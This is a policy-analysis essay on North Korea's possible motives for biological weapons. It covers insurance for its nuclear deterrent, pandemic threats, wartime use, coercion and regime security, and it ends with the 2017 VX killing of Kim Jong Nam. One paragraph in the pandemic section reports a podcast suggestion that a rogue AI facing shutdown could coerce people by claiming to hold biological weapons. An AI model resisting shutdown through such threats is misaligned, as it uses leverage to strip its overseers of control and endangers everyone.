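Martin and Baum mostly asked whether biological weapons could substitute for nuclear ones. For North Korea, the more relevant question is whether biological weapons could serve as a backup. A biological threat makes little difference to an American president who believes that attacking North Korea could mean losing Seoul or Los Angeles, but it could matter to one who expects to destroy the nuclear weapons first. This insurance motive is the best deterrence argument for biological weapons in a country that already has nuclear ones.

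It is reasonable for a country with a small nuclear arsenal to fear losing it to an enemy attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making attacks on nuclear forces, known as "counterforce", much more likely to succeed. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening the sites, hiding the weapons and building many of them. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. They think better sensors are also making weapons harder to hide, and that weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle most.

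The silo figure matters less for North Korea, which relies heavily on launchers that move by road. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, most of their bases are in mountainous terrain, and almost all include a network of underground facilities for the launchers, missiles and warheads. It matters more whether an attacker could find the launchers after they left these bases, and specialists disagree about that.

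FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes a growing ability to attack nuclear forces, even mobile ones. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) argues instead that North Korea has good reason to expect its road-mobile missiles to be highly survivable once they reach hiding places in the field. Iraq's mobile missiles survived a dedicated hunt in fairly open desert in 1991, and the Houthis' missiles in Yemen survived Saudi and Emirati air power and later American air power. Iran's also survived in its recent war, but Israel and the United States had more apparent success against them than the hunters had in the earlier cases, which is roughly the trend that Lieber and Press predicted.

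Much also depends on whether the launchers reach those hiding places. If war comes after weeks of tension, North Korea will presumably have moved them and prepared its warheads. A strike without warning would be far more dangerous for North Korea.

Missiles that survive must get past missile defences. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles and would fire at least two at each target, according to Portal Obronny's *Korea Północna staje się globalną potęgą nuklearną?*, a Polish report that draws on a Bloomberg analysis. That is enough for 22 missiles at most. The report's estimates of North Korea's force fall on either side of this number. In 2024 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at 10 missiles, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thinks it could be as many as 24, and Vann Van Diepen, who writes for 38 North, thinks the country may have up to 48 launchers.

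Targets closer to North Korea are easier to reach. In April 2026 a US defence official testified that the country's missiles can strike South Korea and Japan with nuclear warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026). A deterrent based on threatening Seoul and Tokyo does not depend on getting missiles past the interceptors in Alaska.

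Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* argues that technology has not meaningfully changed the political calculation between nuclear-armed states, and cites North Korea's small arsenal as an example of deterrence that endures. An American president would need great confidence in a disarming strike to risk retaliation against Seoul. Better sensors do not guarantee that confidence, but Kim has to plan for the possibility that a president will have it.

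North Korea is clearly working on the problem, and the solutions it has shown in public are nuclear. It has moved towards solid-fuel missiles, which are exposed for less time before launch and need no fuel trucks that satellites could spot (Heritage Foundation, *North Korea*). It has revealed most of the hull of a nuclear-powered missile submarine (38 North, *New Missiles But Fewer Launches*, 2026), and *What do North Korea’s sub missile tests really prove?* (Honrada, 2026) treats its recent underwater cruise missile launch as part of a drive for a sea-based deterrent that could survive an attack. It has also been expanding its capacity to make fissile material, missiles and mobile launchers (38 North, *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms*, 2026). And it may have decided to delegate some launch authority so that scattered forces could still act after a strike on the leadership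 (Institute for the Study of War, *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture*).

These projects suggest that when North Korea's leaders worry about their warheads, they usually build more of them and hide them better. The projects don't prove that the country has no biological programme as insurance, because a secret one would not show up alongside them.

### What a second deterrent would be worth

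A rough calculation helps show when insurance is valuable. Suppose each North Korean warhead has a 2% chance of surviving a first strike and reaching its target, as it would if, for example, one in ten survived and one in five of those got through. Suppose also that warheads succeed or fail independently. With *n* warheads, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

A second deterrent that works 30% of the time makes a difference only when every warhead has failed, so it raises the chance of successful retaliation by 0.3 × 0.98ⁿ.

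| Warheads | At least one arrives | Added by the second deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 25 points |
| 50 | 64% | 11 points |
| 100 | 87% | 4 points |

A second deterrent is worth a lot as insurance to a country with ten warheads, but not much to one with a hundred. With 57 warheads, Trump's figure, North Korea would have a 68% chance of landing at least one, and the second deterrent would add about 9 percentage points. With 120, the top of the South Korean defence minister's range, the chance would be 91% and the second deterrent would add about 3 points. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported both warhead counts.

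Under these assumptions, North Korea could get the same benefit by building about 18 more warheads, which would also cut the chance of total failure by 30%, whatever the size of its arsenal. SIPRI's estimate of the arsenal rose by about 10 warheads in a year, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has said that the North can make enough fissile material for up to 20 a year, according to Portal Obronny. A biological deterrent would therefore add about as much as one or two years of warhead production.

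Both assumed percentages probably make the insurance motive look stronger than it is. If each warhead had a 10% chance of landing instead of 2%, at least one of the 50 would almost certainly land, and the second deterrent would add less than a fifth of a percentage point. If the warheads' chance stayed at 2% but the second deterrent worked only 10% of the time, it would be worth about five warheads. The example also treats one successful biological attack as equal to one nuclear explosion, which nobody could guarantee.

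Assuming that warheads fail independently, however, may understate the value of the insurance. Warheads can all fail for the same reason. An enemy might discover where they are all stored, or break into the system that carries the launch order. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an enemy defeats the entire nuclear arsenal in one of these ways, and that the biological system would be unaffected.

| Warheads | At least one arrives | Added by the second deterrent |
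|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 26 points |
| 50 | 45% | 17 points |
| 100 | 61% | 12 points |

At 100 warheads, the second deterrent is now worth about three times as much as before. Building more warheads no longer makes it redundant. Even with a thousand, it would add 9 points, because extra warheads don't protect against a failure that affects them all. A leader who fears one catastrophic intelligence failure therefore has a reason to want a different kind of weapon rather than more warheads.

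This works only if the two systems would fail for different reasons. A spy senior enough to reveal the nuclear storage sites might also know about the biological programme, and a strike that killed the people who could order nuclear retaliation might also kill those who could order biological retaliation. If the same spy or strike defeated both systems, the second deterrent would add only about 3 points at 100 warheads.

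Martin's reasoning also counts against adding biological weapons as insurance. If even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, a country with a 61% chance of landing a nuclear warhead is already well protected, and raising the figure to a little over 70% adds little. The extra protection matters mainly against an enemy that is reckless or badly overestimates its chances of success.

These percentages also describe North Korea's chance of retaliating after an attack, which is different from its chance of deterring one. An enemy that does not know about the biological weapons will plan its attack as if North Korea had only nuclear warheads, so a secret biological arsenal might let the regime retaliate but would not prevent the attack.

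### The threat of a pandemic

Koblentz and Martin were discussing retaliation against a particular enemy. A regime with a contagious agent could instead threaten that, if it were about to fall, it would start a pandemic and devastate much of the world.

Such a threat would avoid some of the objections. It does not require predictable effects in any one place, and Koblentz himself says that delay and uncertainty matter less in attacks on a whole society than in attacks on troops. Vaccinating an army would not remove the danger. Even countries that have no quarrel with North Korea would have a reason to want the attack on that country called off.

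In an interview with the biosecurity researcher Andrew Snyder-Beattie for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that a rogue AI trying to avoid being shut down would be in "a very strong negotiating position" if it could say it had biological weapons able to kill everyone, though he called the idea a bit speculative. Snyder-Beattie replied that better pandemic preparations could make the weapons less appealing, which is deterrence by denial. A government facing overthrow would be in a similar position to the AI, except that its leaders could catch the disease.

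A threat to start a pandemic is hard to believe while the regime expects to survive, because the disease would probably reach its own people and China, its main ally. The threat becomes more believable if the leaders expect to die within days and so have less to lose. At best, then, it could deter an attempt to overthrow the government. In its nuclear law, North Korea already threatens a nuclear strike in response to an attack on the leadership, so the pandemic threat would add to deterrence only if an enemy thought it could stop that strike.

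The problem of secrecy is also worst for a pandemic weapon. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy life on Earth if the country is attacked, but the machine deters no one because the Soviets have not yet announced it. A secret pandemic weapon would have the same flaw. Announcing it would only partly solve the problem, because a government could not prove that the pathogen would cause a pandemic without causing one, whereas it can test a nuclear bomb underground.

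One reply is that suspicion may be enough to deter. Israel has never declared its nuclear weapons, but other governments take them into account. North Korea's enemies already suspect it of having biological weapons, and a cautious president might hesitate to corner a government that could have them. By Martin's logic, the suspicion would not have to be strong.

The comparison with Israel is weaker than it looks, because an adversary that suspects a biological weapon can prepare vaccines and treatments, or strike first. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda, despite doubts inside the government about the intelligence. In 2003 American intelligence believed that Iraq had stocks of biological agents and a programme larger and more advanced than in 1991. That belief did not deter the invasion,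 and the US government used it as one of its arguments for going to war. North Korea is in a much stronger position than Iraq was because it has nuclear weapons, but that means most of the deterrence comes from those weapons.

Kim could instead keep the weapon secret and reveal it privately in a crisis. But a new claim from a government close to defeat would look like a bluff, and any evidence good enough to show that the weapon was real would help the other side prepare.

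If North Korea wanted to deter attack by making other states suspect it has biological weapons, it would have good reason to encourage that suspicion. Yet it denies having a biological programme at all, while constantly boasting about its nuclear weapons. The denial avoids the consequences of admitting a treaty violation, and North Korea could still be keeping a weapon in reserve. But the denial fits a programme meant for covert use, or one that nobody has bothered to close, better than it fits a deterrent.

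## Wartime use and coercion below the nuclear threshold

A weapon that fails as a deterrent can still be useful in a war. North Korea might want something more powerful than shells and rockets but less drastic than a nuclear strike, which would probably end the regime. Biological weapons could in principle fill that gap, but so could chemical weapons, which North Korea almost certainly has and whose purpose analysts have studied much more closely.

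### Why North Korea kept its chemical weapons

North Korea seems to have changed how it saw the role of its chemical weapons as its nuclear programme advanced. Bermudez (2015), in *North Korea's Development of a Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, argues that in the 1960s and 1970s the leadership treated them as a substitute for a nuclear deterrent. It then studied the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States soundly defeated Iraq even though Iraq had chemical weapons. Bermudez thinks the leadership probably concluded that only nuclear weapons could deter the United States, and came to see chemical weapons as basic tools for fighting a war. He warns that much of this is inference.

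Varriale (2018), in *North Korea's Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, asks what the chemical weapons are good for now. Her main answer is that they suit the early part of a war, when North Korea would need to offset stronger South Korean and American forces but nuclear use might escalate the war too quickly. She expects them to hinder those forces in three ways:

- They could deny or delay access to important areas, including the ports that reinforcements would use.
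- They would force troops to work in protective suits, which slows them down.
- They would complicate the fighting, because nobody could tell whether an incoming warhead was chemical or conventional.

She adds that uncertainty about what North Korea has makes any attempt to overthrow the regime look riskier. The programme also gives the country skills and equipment to sell. In 2016 a North Korean technical delegation took valves and thermometers of a kind used in chemical weapons programmes to Syria.

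Varriale says she is not covering biological weapons, but she mentions a reported boast in 1980 by Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, that North Korea had succeeded in producing "poisonous gas and bacterial weapons". If he said it, he thought of the two together, but gas and bacterial weapons would behave very differently in a war.

### How much of this applies to disease

The biggest difference between chemical and biological weapons is timing. A nerve agent can disable a soldier within minutes, while a disease usually takes days to develop, and infected soldiers can keep fighting in the meantime. To matter in the first days of a war, a biological attack would have to come before the war began. Only the side that starts the war can plan for that, so the weapon would be of little use to North Korea if it came under surprise attack. It would be better suited to a planned invasion of the South,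 but US intelligence agencies think North Korea is much less likely to choose an offensive strategy than a coercive one through 2030, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for Leveraging Nuclear Weapons Through 2030* (2023).

The delay before disease takes effect matters less in a war that lasts for weeks. Disease might then weaken reinforcements or the civilian workforce that supports them. This is probably the best military case for biological weapons, but it applies in few situations. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows nuclear use to keep a war from dragging on, so if a war lasted long enough for disease to matter, the law would already permit a nuclear strike.

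Varriale's point about blocking ports and roads applies poorly to biological weapons. Contamination blocks a port or road when the enemy knows about it and stays away, but a biological attack does most of its damage while it goes unnoticed. North Korea could announce the attack to keep troops out, but this would also give doctors more time to respond.

The point about protective suits partly weakens the case for biological weapons. A military mask that keeps out chemical agents generally keeps out airborne germs as well, so an army that expects chemical attacks is already better prepared for biological ones. However, the mask helps only while soldiers have a reason to wear it, and nobody can wear one for weeks. Chemical weapons alone create most of the confusion about incoming warheads. Adding a biological possibility would make the defenders' work harder, but probably not by much.

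The argument from uncertainty carries over best. Anthony Cordesman, a military analyst at CSIS, told Congress that even the "mere possibility" of North Korean biological weapons gives the country deterrent and strategic leverage (Cordesman (2018), in *Written Testimony, House Foreign Affairs*). Since North Korea's enemies already suspect it has such weapons, better ones would add to this leverage only if outsiders found out about them. So this could be a reason to keep a programme, or to let people think there is one, but not much of a reason to improve it.

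In the same testimony, reproduced in CSIS's *More Than A Nuclear Threat*, Cordesman shares Koblentz's concern about unpredictable effects. Unpredictability is a bigger problem for battlefield use than for deterrence, because a general has to coordinate the weapon with an advance or a retreat. A weapon that might do nothing, or might infect his own troops a week later, is hard to plan around.

The National Intelligence Council judges in its estimate that North Korea is unlikely to use nuclear weapons unless Kim Jong Un thinks that his regime is in peril and that he cannot achieve his goals by "conventional or chemical means". The judgment does not mention biological means. The public text is short and the omission could be accidental, but the American analysts evidently expect North Korea to turn to chemical weapons just before nuclear ones.

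### RAND's account of peace, crisis and war

The most detailed public study of the question is Bennett, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Risks of North Korean Chemical and Biological Weapons, Electromagnetic Pulse, and Cyber Threats*, a joint project of RAND and the Asan Institute in Seoul. They expect North Korea to behave differently in three situations:

| Situation | Expected use of chemical and biological weapons |
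|---|---|
| Peace | Mostly avoided, for fear of retaliation that could end the regime |
| Crisis | Possibly more aggressive, because the regime's survival is already in some danger |
| Major war | Very aggressive, together with nuclear weapons and cyberattacks |

In the invasion they imagine, chemical weapons would have to do serious damage to ground forces and biological weapons would have to disrupt air operations from South Korea. They suggest that North Korea has not invaded partly because it doubts this would work. It may not know what its weapons can do, since it has little experience of using them under realistic conditions. They call its stock of biological weapons an "unknown quantity" but repeat the common estimate of 2,500 to 5,000 tons for its chemical weapons.

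The researchers write that in a major war the regime would "undoubtedly" use its weapons of mass destruction, though their summary says only that it "likely" would. They reason that a regime facing destruction has nothing left to lose. That is plausible, but Nazi Germany had thousands of tons of nerve agent and never used it in battle, even as Allied armies destroyed the regime. Its leaders feared retaliation in kind, and individual commanders may also have been thinking of their own futures. North Korea might act differently, but "undoubtedly" is too strong for a judgment that rests on open sources and the researchers' military experience.

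Even if the prediction is right, we can't infer much about demand from it. A regime that fires everything it has in its last days will use biological weapons if it has them, but they may not change the outcome enough to be worth developing. Bennett and colleagues don't compare a North Korea that has them with one that has only nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons.

According to one comparison of chemical and biological weapons in peacetime, North Korea seems to believe that very limited chemical use looks powerful but is less likely than even very limited biological use to bring serious retaliation. If so, Pyongyang would see chemical weapons as the middle ground between conventional and nuclear weapons, and biological weapons as closer to nuclear ones.

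### Whether a nuclear shield makes lesser attacks safer

Cold War theorists noticed that nuclear weapons could make large conflicts less likely but small ones more likely, which they called the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither wants a nuclear war, each may feel free to attack in ways too small to start one. The paradox applies to North Korea if its leaders believe that their nuclear arsenal protects them from serious retaliation for a limited attack. In that case, the arsenal would make biological weapons more useful to them.

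The usual comparison is with Pakistan (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Pakistan tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, and the next year its troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir and started a limited war.

North Korea's best-known attacks of the nuclear period came in 2010. In March a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. In November North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korea returned fire after the shelling but did not retaliate militarily for the *Cheonan*. According to Bennett and colleagues, South Korea and the United States feared that even a limited response could lead to further casualties and possibly a major war.

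The longer record supports the paradox less than this suggests. North Korea was at least as violent before it had nuclear weapons. It seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969. In 1983 its agents bombed a South Korean delegation in Rangoon, killing 21 people, and in 1987 they destroyed an airliner carrying 115. When North Korea sank the *Cheonan* in 2010, it had tested only two nuclear devices. Its arsenal has since grown to dozens of warheads, but it has not carried out another attack on South Korea as deadly. The National Intelligence Council says that Kim Jong Un has relied largely on non-lethal coercion throughout his rule.

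North Korean artillery has threatened Seoul for decades, so South Korean and American presidents had good reason to avoid escalation even before the North's first nuclear test. It is hard to say how much nuclear weapons have added to allied restraint.

Experts disagree about whether nuclear weapons will make North Korea more aggressive below the nuclear threshold. The National Intelligence Council thinks Kim may take greater conventional risks because he believes nuclear weapons will deter an unacceptably strong response. The Pentagon had similarly told Congress that the weapons might permit "more frequent coercive behavior" and raise Kim's tolerance for risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD: North Korea is Committed to its Nuclear Forces* (2018). Roehrig and Logan (2024), in *Deterring a Nuclear North Korea*, think that deterrence of a major war is stronger than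 many people fear, but that lesser aggression is harder to deter and that a maturing arsenal might encourage it. Roy, in *Why North Korean Nuclear Blackmail Is Unlikely*, thinks even the expanded arsenal is unlikely to embolden North Korea to attack more aggressively with conventional forces.

The evidence since 2010 fits Roy's view somewhat better, but 15 years is a short time, and the arsenal has become much more capable only recently. Bennett and colleagues also worry that a "nuclear shadow" could lead North Korea to use chemical and biological weapons more aggressively in peacetime.

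The paradox applies only to small biological attacks, and North Korea has other ways to carry out small attacks. Nuclear weapons shield an attacker when the victim decides that retaliating for what it has suffered isn't worth the risk of nuclear war. That was the case after a torpedo attack on one ship, but it would not be after an epidemic that killed tens of thousands of people.

### Why demands are harder to enforce than warnings

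A government that gives in to coercion usually has to do so publicly, which governments hate, whereas one that is deterred only has to continue not acting. The coercer also usually has less at stake. A state's threat to fight to the death is credible when its survival is in danger, but much less credible when the dispute is over an island or an economic concession.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, two American political scientists, argue in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to coercion. They say coercive threats work best when a state can credibly take what it wants by force or can punish the target with little harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are bad at both because they tend to destroy whatever the dispute is about, and using one would do enormous harm to the user's own interests.

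They tested this on 210 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001, and describe the results at length in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book. Each threat was a demand backed by the threat of force. It counts as a success only if the target met the whole demand and the coercer did not have to use force. Some threats were made by several states together, so the data contain 242 pairs of coercer and target. The coercer had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs.

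| | Coercer had nuclear weapons | Coercer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against a target without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Coercer made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

The difference in predicted success between nuclear and non-nuclear coercers was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Only ten of the 49 threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 34%. Some of the 49 also belong to the same crisis, such as the American, British and French demands on Serbia in 1998, which are counted separately, but the results hardly changed when Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only the main coercer in each crisis. A large nuclear advantage looks unlikely given these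 results, but a modest one is harder to rule out.

A common objection is that nuclear states may choose harder disputes, which would hide the advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that 51% of nuclear states' demands were about territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. This partly answers the objection, but the cases could differ in other ways. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* point out that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and that some results may depend on arbitrary choices about which state counts as the challenger. Political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued against Sechser and Fuhrmann that nuclear superiority does help in crises.

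A newer paper, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026), suggests that both sides have asked the question badly. It separates threats that grow out of a crisis from threats that take the target by surprise. A state that sees a crisis coming can back out if it is outmatched, so the states that remain tend to be evenly matched and nobody can predict who will win. A surprised target had no chance to back out, so the nuclear balance should matter more in those cases. A 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the overall success rate of nuclear coercion at 30%.

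None of this evidence comes from a nuclear-armed North Korea, because Sechser and Fuhrmann's data end in 2001. The data do include North Korea as a target. In 1968 it refused an American demand to release the *Pueblo*, although the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and North Korea had none.

### Coercing with a weapon one denies having

Biological weapons fail Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions for coercion at least as badly as nuclear weapons do. They cannot seize territory, and North Korea would face serious consequences for using them unless the attack stayed anonymous. But the victim of an anonymous attack would not know what it must do to prevent another, so North Korea would have to give up much of its deniability to get a concession.

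Coercion also needs a credible promise to stop. Roehrig and Logan quote the theorist Thomas Schelling's point that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other side believes it won't be shot if it stops. A government that denies having a weapon cannot promise not to use it. If people later fell ill, the target could not easily tell whether the attacker had broken its promise or the outbreak was natural. With a contagious agent, the attacker might be unable to stop the harm even if it wanted to.

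South Africa and Israel are partial precedents, because they made coercive threats while keeping their nuclear weapons undeclared. Sechser and Fuhrmann list eleven cases in which these threats failed, including South Africa's demands that its neighbours stop supporting the African National Congress. But the two countries threatened conventional force in these disputes, so we can't tell from these failures whether hints about a secret weapon would have worked.

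North Korea has tried deniable coercion at least once, in cyberspace. In 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures, destroyed data and demanded that the studio withdraw a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un. Sony cancelled the main cinema release but later showed the film in some cinemas and online. The demand worked partly because it was obvious who would benefit, which also helped people guess who was behind the attack. President Obama blamed North Korea and promised a proportional response. The United States imposed some sanctions in January 2015, but Bennett and colleagues think it never really followed through.

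North Korea got away with the hack because the stakes were low. A film studio can postpone a film at modest cost, but a South Korean president who gave in to a biological threat would encourage more threats. The US government was also willing to treat the hack as less than an act of war, and it would be very unlikely to treat a deliberate outbreak that way.

Downes and Glaser's argument suggests that a secret weapon might help North Korea if it revealed the weapon during a crisis, because the other side would not have considered it when deciding to stand firm. This extends their theory, which is about nuclear threats. As with deterrence, a claim made so late might look like a bluff. North Korea could get a similar effect by revealing an unexpected nuclear capability.

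CSIS's *Revisionist Ambitions and the Changing International Order* argues that North Korea is building a broad range of conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction to coerce and dominate the South. That may be right about the arsenal as a whole, but the argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the North has to deny having them, while it can openly use its other weapons to intimidate people.

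### The weapons North Korea shows in public

Artillery is North Korea's oldest means of coercion below the nuclear threshold. According to *Asymmetric WMD Threats* (Lee, 2022), North Korea keeps about 70% of its ground forces in the south of the country, with long-range guns and rocket launchers that can hit greater Seoul. It can fire one shell or thousands and stop whenever it likes, so a leader who wants to apply pressure gradually would find artillery much easier to control than disease.

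North Korea's cyber forces bring in money and are useful in peacetime as well as in war. Lee estimates that there are roughly 7,000 hackers and considers them a more realistic and immediate threat than the country's nuclear weapons and missiles. In a war they might disrupt ports, transport and military communications, much as Varriale expects chemical weapons to do. Bennett and colleagues, however, doubt that North Korea can be sure of causing major damage with cyberattacks.

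North Korea's newest investment is in drones. Kim Jong Un has repeatedly ordered the development of drones with AI since 2024, and the ruling party's congress made them a major priority in February 2026, according to the political scientist Kim Sang-bae in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*. North Korea has since shown small AI models working in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. It has also gained experience of drone and electronic warfare from Russia's war in Ukraine, and received air defence and electronic warfare equipment from Russia. Drones can attack air bases and supply depots within hours, and the army can practise with them in the open.

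North Korea is also filling the gap with small nuclear weapons, such as the purported 5-kiloton device that Admiral Correll described. These could destroy a port or an airfield, whereas a biological weapon could at best disrupt it for a while. But using a small nuclear weapon would still cross the nuclear threshold, so these weapons don't replace an option below it. The US has said that Kim's regime would not survive any nuclear use, and Kim may believe this applies even to a very small bomb. So tactical nuclear weapons reduce the need for biological ones mainly in wars that North Korea already expects to turn nuclear.

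North Korea could still have a secret biological programme, but the more it can do with drones, rockets and hackers, the fewer military uses remain for biological weapons. The main remaining use is killing people without anyone being sure there was an attack, which most of the visible weapons cannot do.

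## Regime survival, covert killing and institutional motives

The enemies a dictator fears most are often people he knows. A general with troops near the capital, an ambitious relative or a senior official who has fled abroad can threaten the ruling family without threatening the country. Kim Jong Un might find biological weapons useful against such people, even if the weapons add little to deterrence or to his ability to fight a war with the South.

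Nuclear weapons give Kim Jong Un little protection against individual rivals and coup plotters. He cannot fire a nuclear missile at one man in Macau, and a threat to bomb Pyongyang would not stop a coup there, because the bomb would kill his supporters along with the plotters. The officers who guard the warheads might also be part of the plot.

Nuclear weapons can't prevent an uprising in North Korea, but they may deter foreign governments from helping the rebels. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear programme eight years earlier, and North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarming had left Libya open to attack. A foreign government would be much more reluctant to back rebels in a country with dozens of warheads.

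### The theory of regime security

Gregory Koblentz doubts that biological weapons can deter a foreign attack, but he also wrote the main theory of why rulers might want them for use against enemies at home. He published it in 2013, when Syria's government was using chemical weapons in a civil war. Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* reproduces the abstract, in which he argues that scholars had concentrated on foreign threats and neglected coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals.

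The theory begins with a government that lacks political legitimacy and faces organised opposition. Sending soldiers takes a lot of manpower, especially against fighters in remote areas or crowded towns. According to Poor Toulabi's summary of this literature, chemical or biological weapons can then look attractive because the opponents usually have no protection and cannot retaliate in kind, and because the government can use the weapons covertly to reduce the risk of foreign condemnation. It may build weapons for this purpose or turn existing ones on its own people.

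Koblentz's two cases are South Africa and Iraq. South Africa's programme, which produced weapons for assassination and sabotage, fits the theory well. Iraq fits only partly. Saddam Hussein's government used chemical weapons against Iraqi Kurds and Shia, but it had started the chemical programme with foreign enemies in mind. Syria did the same. The theory may therefore better explain how rulers use such weapons than why they first acquire them. One hint of an earlier domestic motive in Iraq comes from UN inspectors, who thought some of the work in its first biological effort, from 1974 to 1978, looked more like regime protection or "dirty tricks" than a military programme.

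Most of the evidence for domestic use also concerns chemical weapons. Rhodesia's white minority government, which fought African nationalist guerrillas in the 1970s, relied mainly on industrial and agricultural chemicals, and the biological side of its programme seems to have produced very little. Disease is a poor weapon against a revolt because it is slow and the rebels live among people the government wants to keep alive.

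A ruler may also fear the weapon, since anyone working in the laboratory would have access to something that could kill him. One Libyan official told American investigators that Gaddafi had judged a planned biological programme too dangerous and ended it before 1993.

Koblentz warns that governments that overlook regime security may choose the wrong strategies for deterrence and nonproliferation. For example, a threat to punish the whole country may have little effect on a leader who wants a weapon because he fears his own generals.

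### Whether the theory fits North Korea

Poor Toulabi compared combinations of conditions for starting programmes as well as for ending them. He looked at seven decisions since 1946 to start pursuing biological weapons and found two combinations that between them cover all seven:

| Conditions at the start | Cases |
|---|---|
| A long-standing rival with biological weapons, and low domestic unrest | Egypt, France, Iraq (twice), North Korea |
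| High domestic unrest, no rival with biological weapons, and no change of regime under way | Rhodesia, South Africa |

High unrest is therefore associated with biological programmes in states that don't face this kind of foreign threat, but North Korea does face one. In Poor Toulabi's regression, states with more unrest were actually somewhat less likely to start a biological programme.

Seven cases are very few, and the first combination also describes Britain when it stopped pursuing biological weapons. Poor Toulabi calls his date for North Korea, 1964, uncertain. The exact date may not matter much, though, because the rival was presumably the United States, which had biological weapons throughout the 1960s. He also cites a 1999 South Korean press report that Kim Il Sung ordered the work because he thought biological weapons would be "most effective in war in the future". If the report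 is right, Kim was thinking about foreign enemies.

A programme can acquire new purposes after it starts, as Iraq's and Syria's chemical programmes did, so regime security might matter in North Korea now. The theory fits worse inside the country and better outside it because the state controls its people tightly. Kim has informers, prison camps and a loyal security service. When he turned against his powerful uncle Jang Song Thaek in 2013, state media showed guards taking Jang from a party meeting, and the government executed him within days, with no need for an exotic weapon. Even if the calm rests on fear and breaks suddenly, troops with rifles would act faster than a disease, and a disease would not save Kim if the troops had changed sides.

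Exiles are a different problem because North Korea cannot arrest them abroad. In 2010 South Korea arrested two North Korean agents sent to kill Hwang Jang-yop, the most senior official ever to defect. The clearest case is the 2017 killing of Kim Jong-nam, Kim Jong-un's half-brother, in Malaysia.

### The killing of Kim Jong Nam

Kim Jong Nam was the eldest son of Kim Jong Il, North Korea's previous leader, and for several years people expected him to succeed his father. He fell out of favour around 2001 and went into exile. As a member of the ruling family living abroad, he was a possible replacement for his half-brother, Kim Jong Un, if a foreign government or plotters wanted one from the same family.

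On the morning of 13 February 2017, Kim Jong Nam was waiting at Kuala Lumpur's airport for a flight to Macau when two women approached him, smeared a liquid on his face and walked away. He went to airport staff for help and died about 20 minutes after the attack, according to Arms Control Association's *VX Use in Assassination “Reprehensible”* (2017). He was travelling on a passport in the name of Kim Chol.

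Malaysian police took swabs from Kim Jong Nam's face and eyes. On 24 February they announced that the government's Chemistry Department had identified the nerve agent VX, as Radio Free Asia's *VX Nerve Agent Found on Kim Jong Nam’s Face* (2017) reports. The police chief said the preliminary tests showed this "with certainty". Nobody had decontaminated the airport terminal in the 11 days since the attack, Associated Press (2017) noted, though nobody else is known to have died.

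Investigators linked the killing to North Korea through the people involved, because the use of VX alone did not show who was responsible. The only earlier known assassinations with VX were carried out in the 1990s by a private group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Malaysian Police Say Kim Jong Nam Killed with VX Nerve Agent* (2017). Security cameras had recorded the attack, and police soon arrested the two women, an Indonesian and a Vietnamese, who said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show. Police also identified several North Koreans who had left Malaysia on the day of the killing. By 22 February they also wanted to question a North Korean diplomat, according to Attewill's *Kim Jong-Nam killed by VX nerve agent* (2017). North Korea denied any part in the death.

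Malaysia had been one of the few countries with working diplomatic and business ties to North Korea, but it expelled the North Korean ambassador and ended visa-free travel. North Korea then barred Malaysians, including embassy staff, from leaving the country, and Malaysia did the same to North Koreans. On 7 March a Malaysian envoy gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) the results of the VX tests, in a statement that Malay Mail published under the headline *Those behind Jong-nam killing will be brought to justice, Malaysia tells OPCW* (2017).

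That did not happen. By the end of the month Malaysia had agreed to hand over the body and let the North Korean suspects still in the country go home, in return for nine Malaysians stuck in Pyongyang. No North Korean ever stood trial. Prosecutors dropped the murder charges against both women in 2019, and one of them pleaded guilty to causing injury. North Korea broke off diplomatic relations only in 2021, over Malaysia's extradition of a North Korean businessman to the United States.

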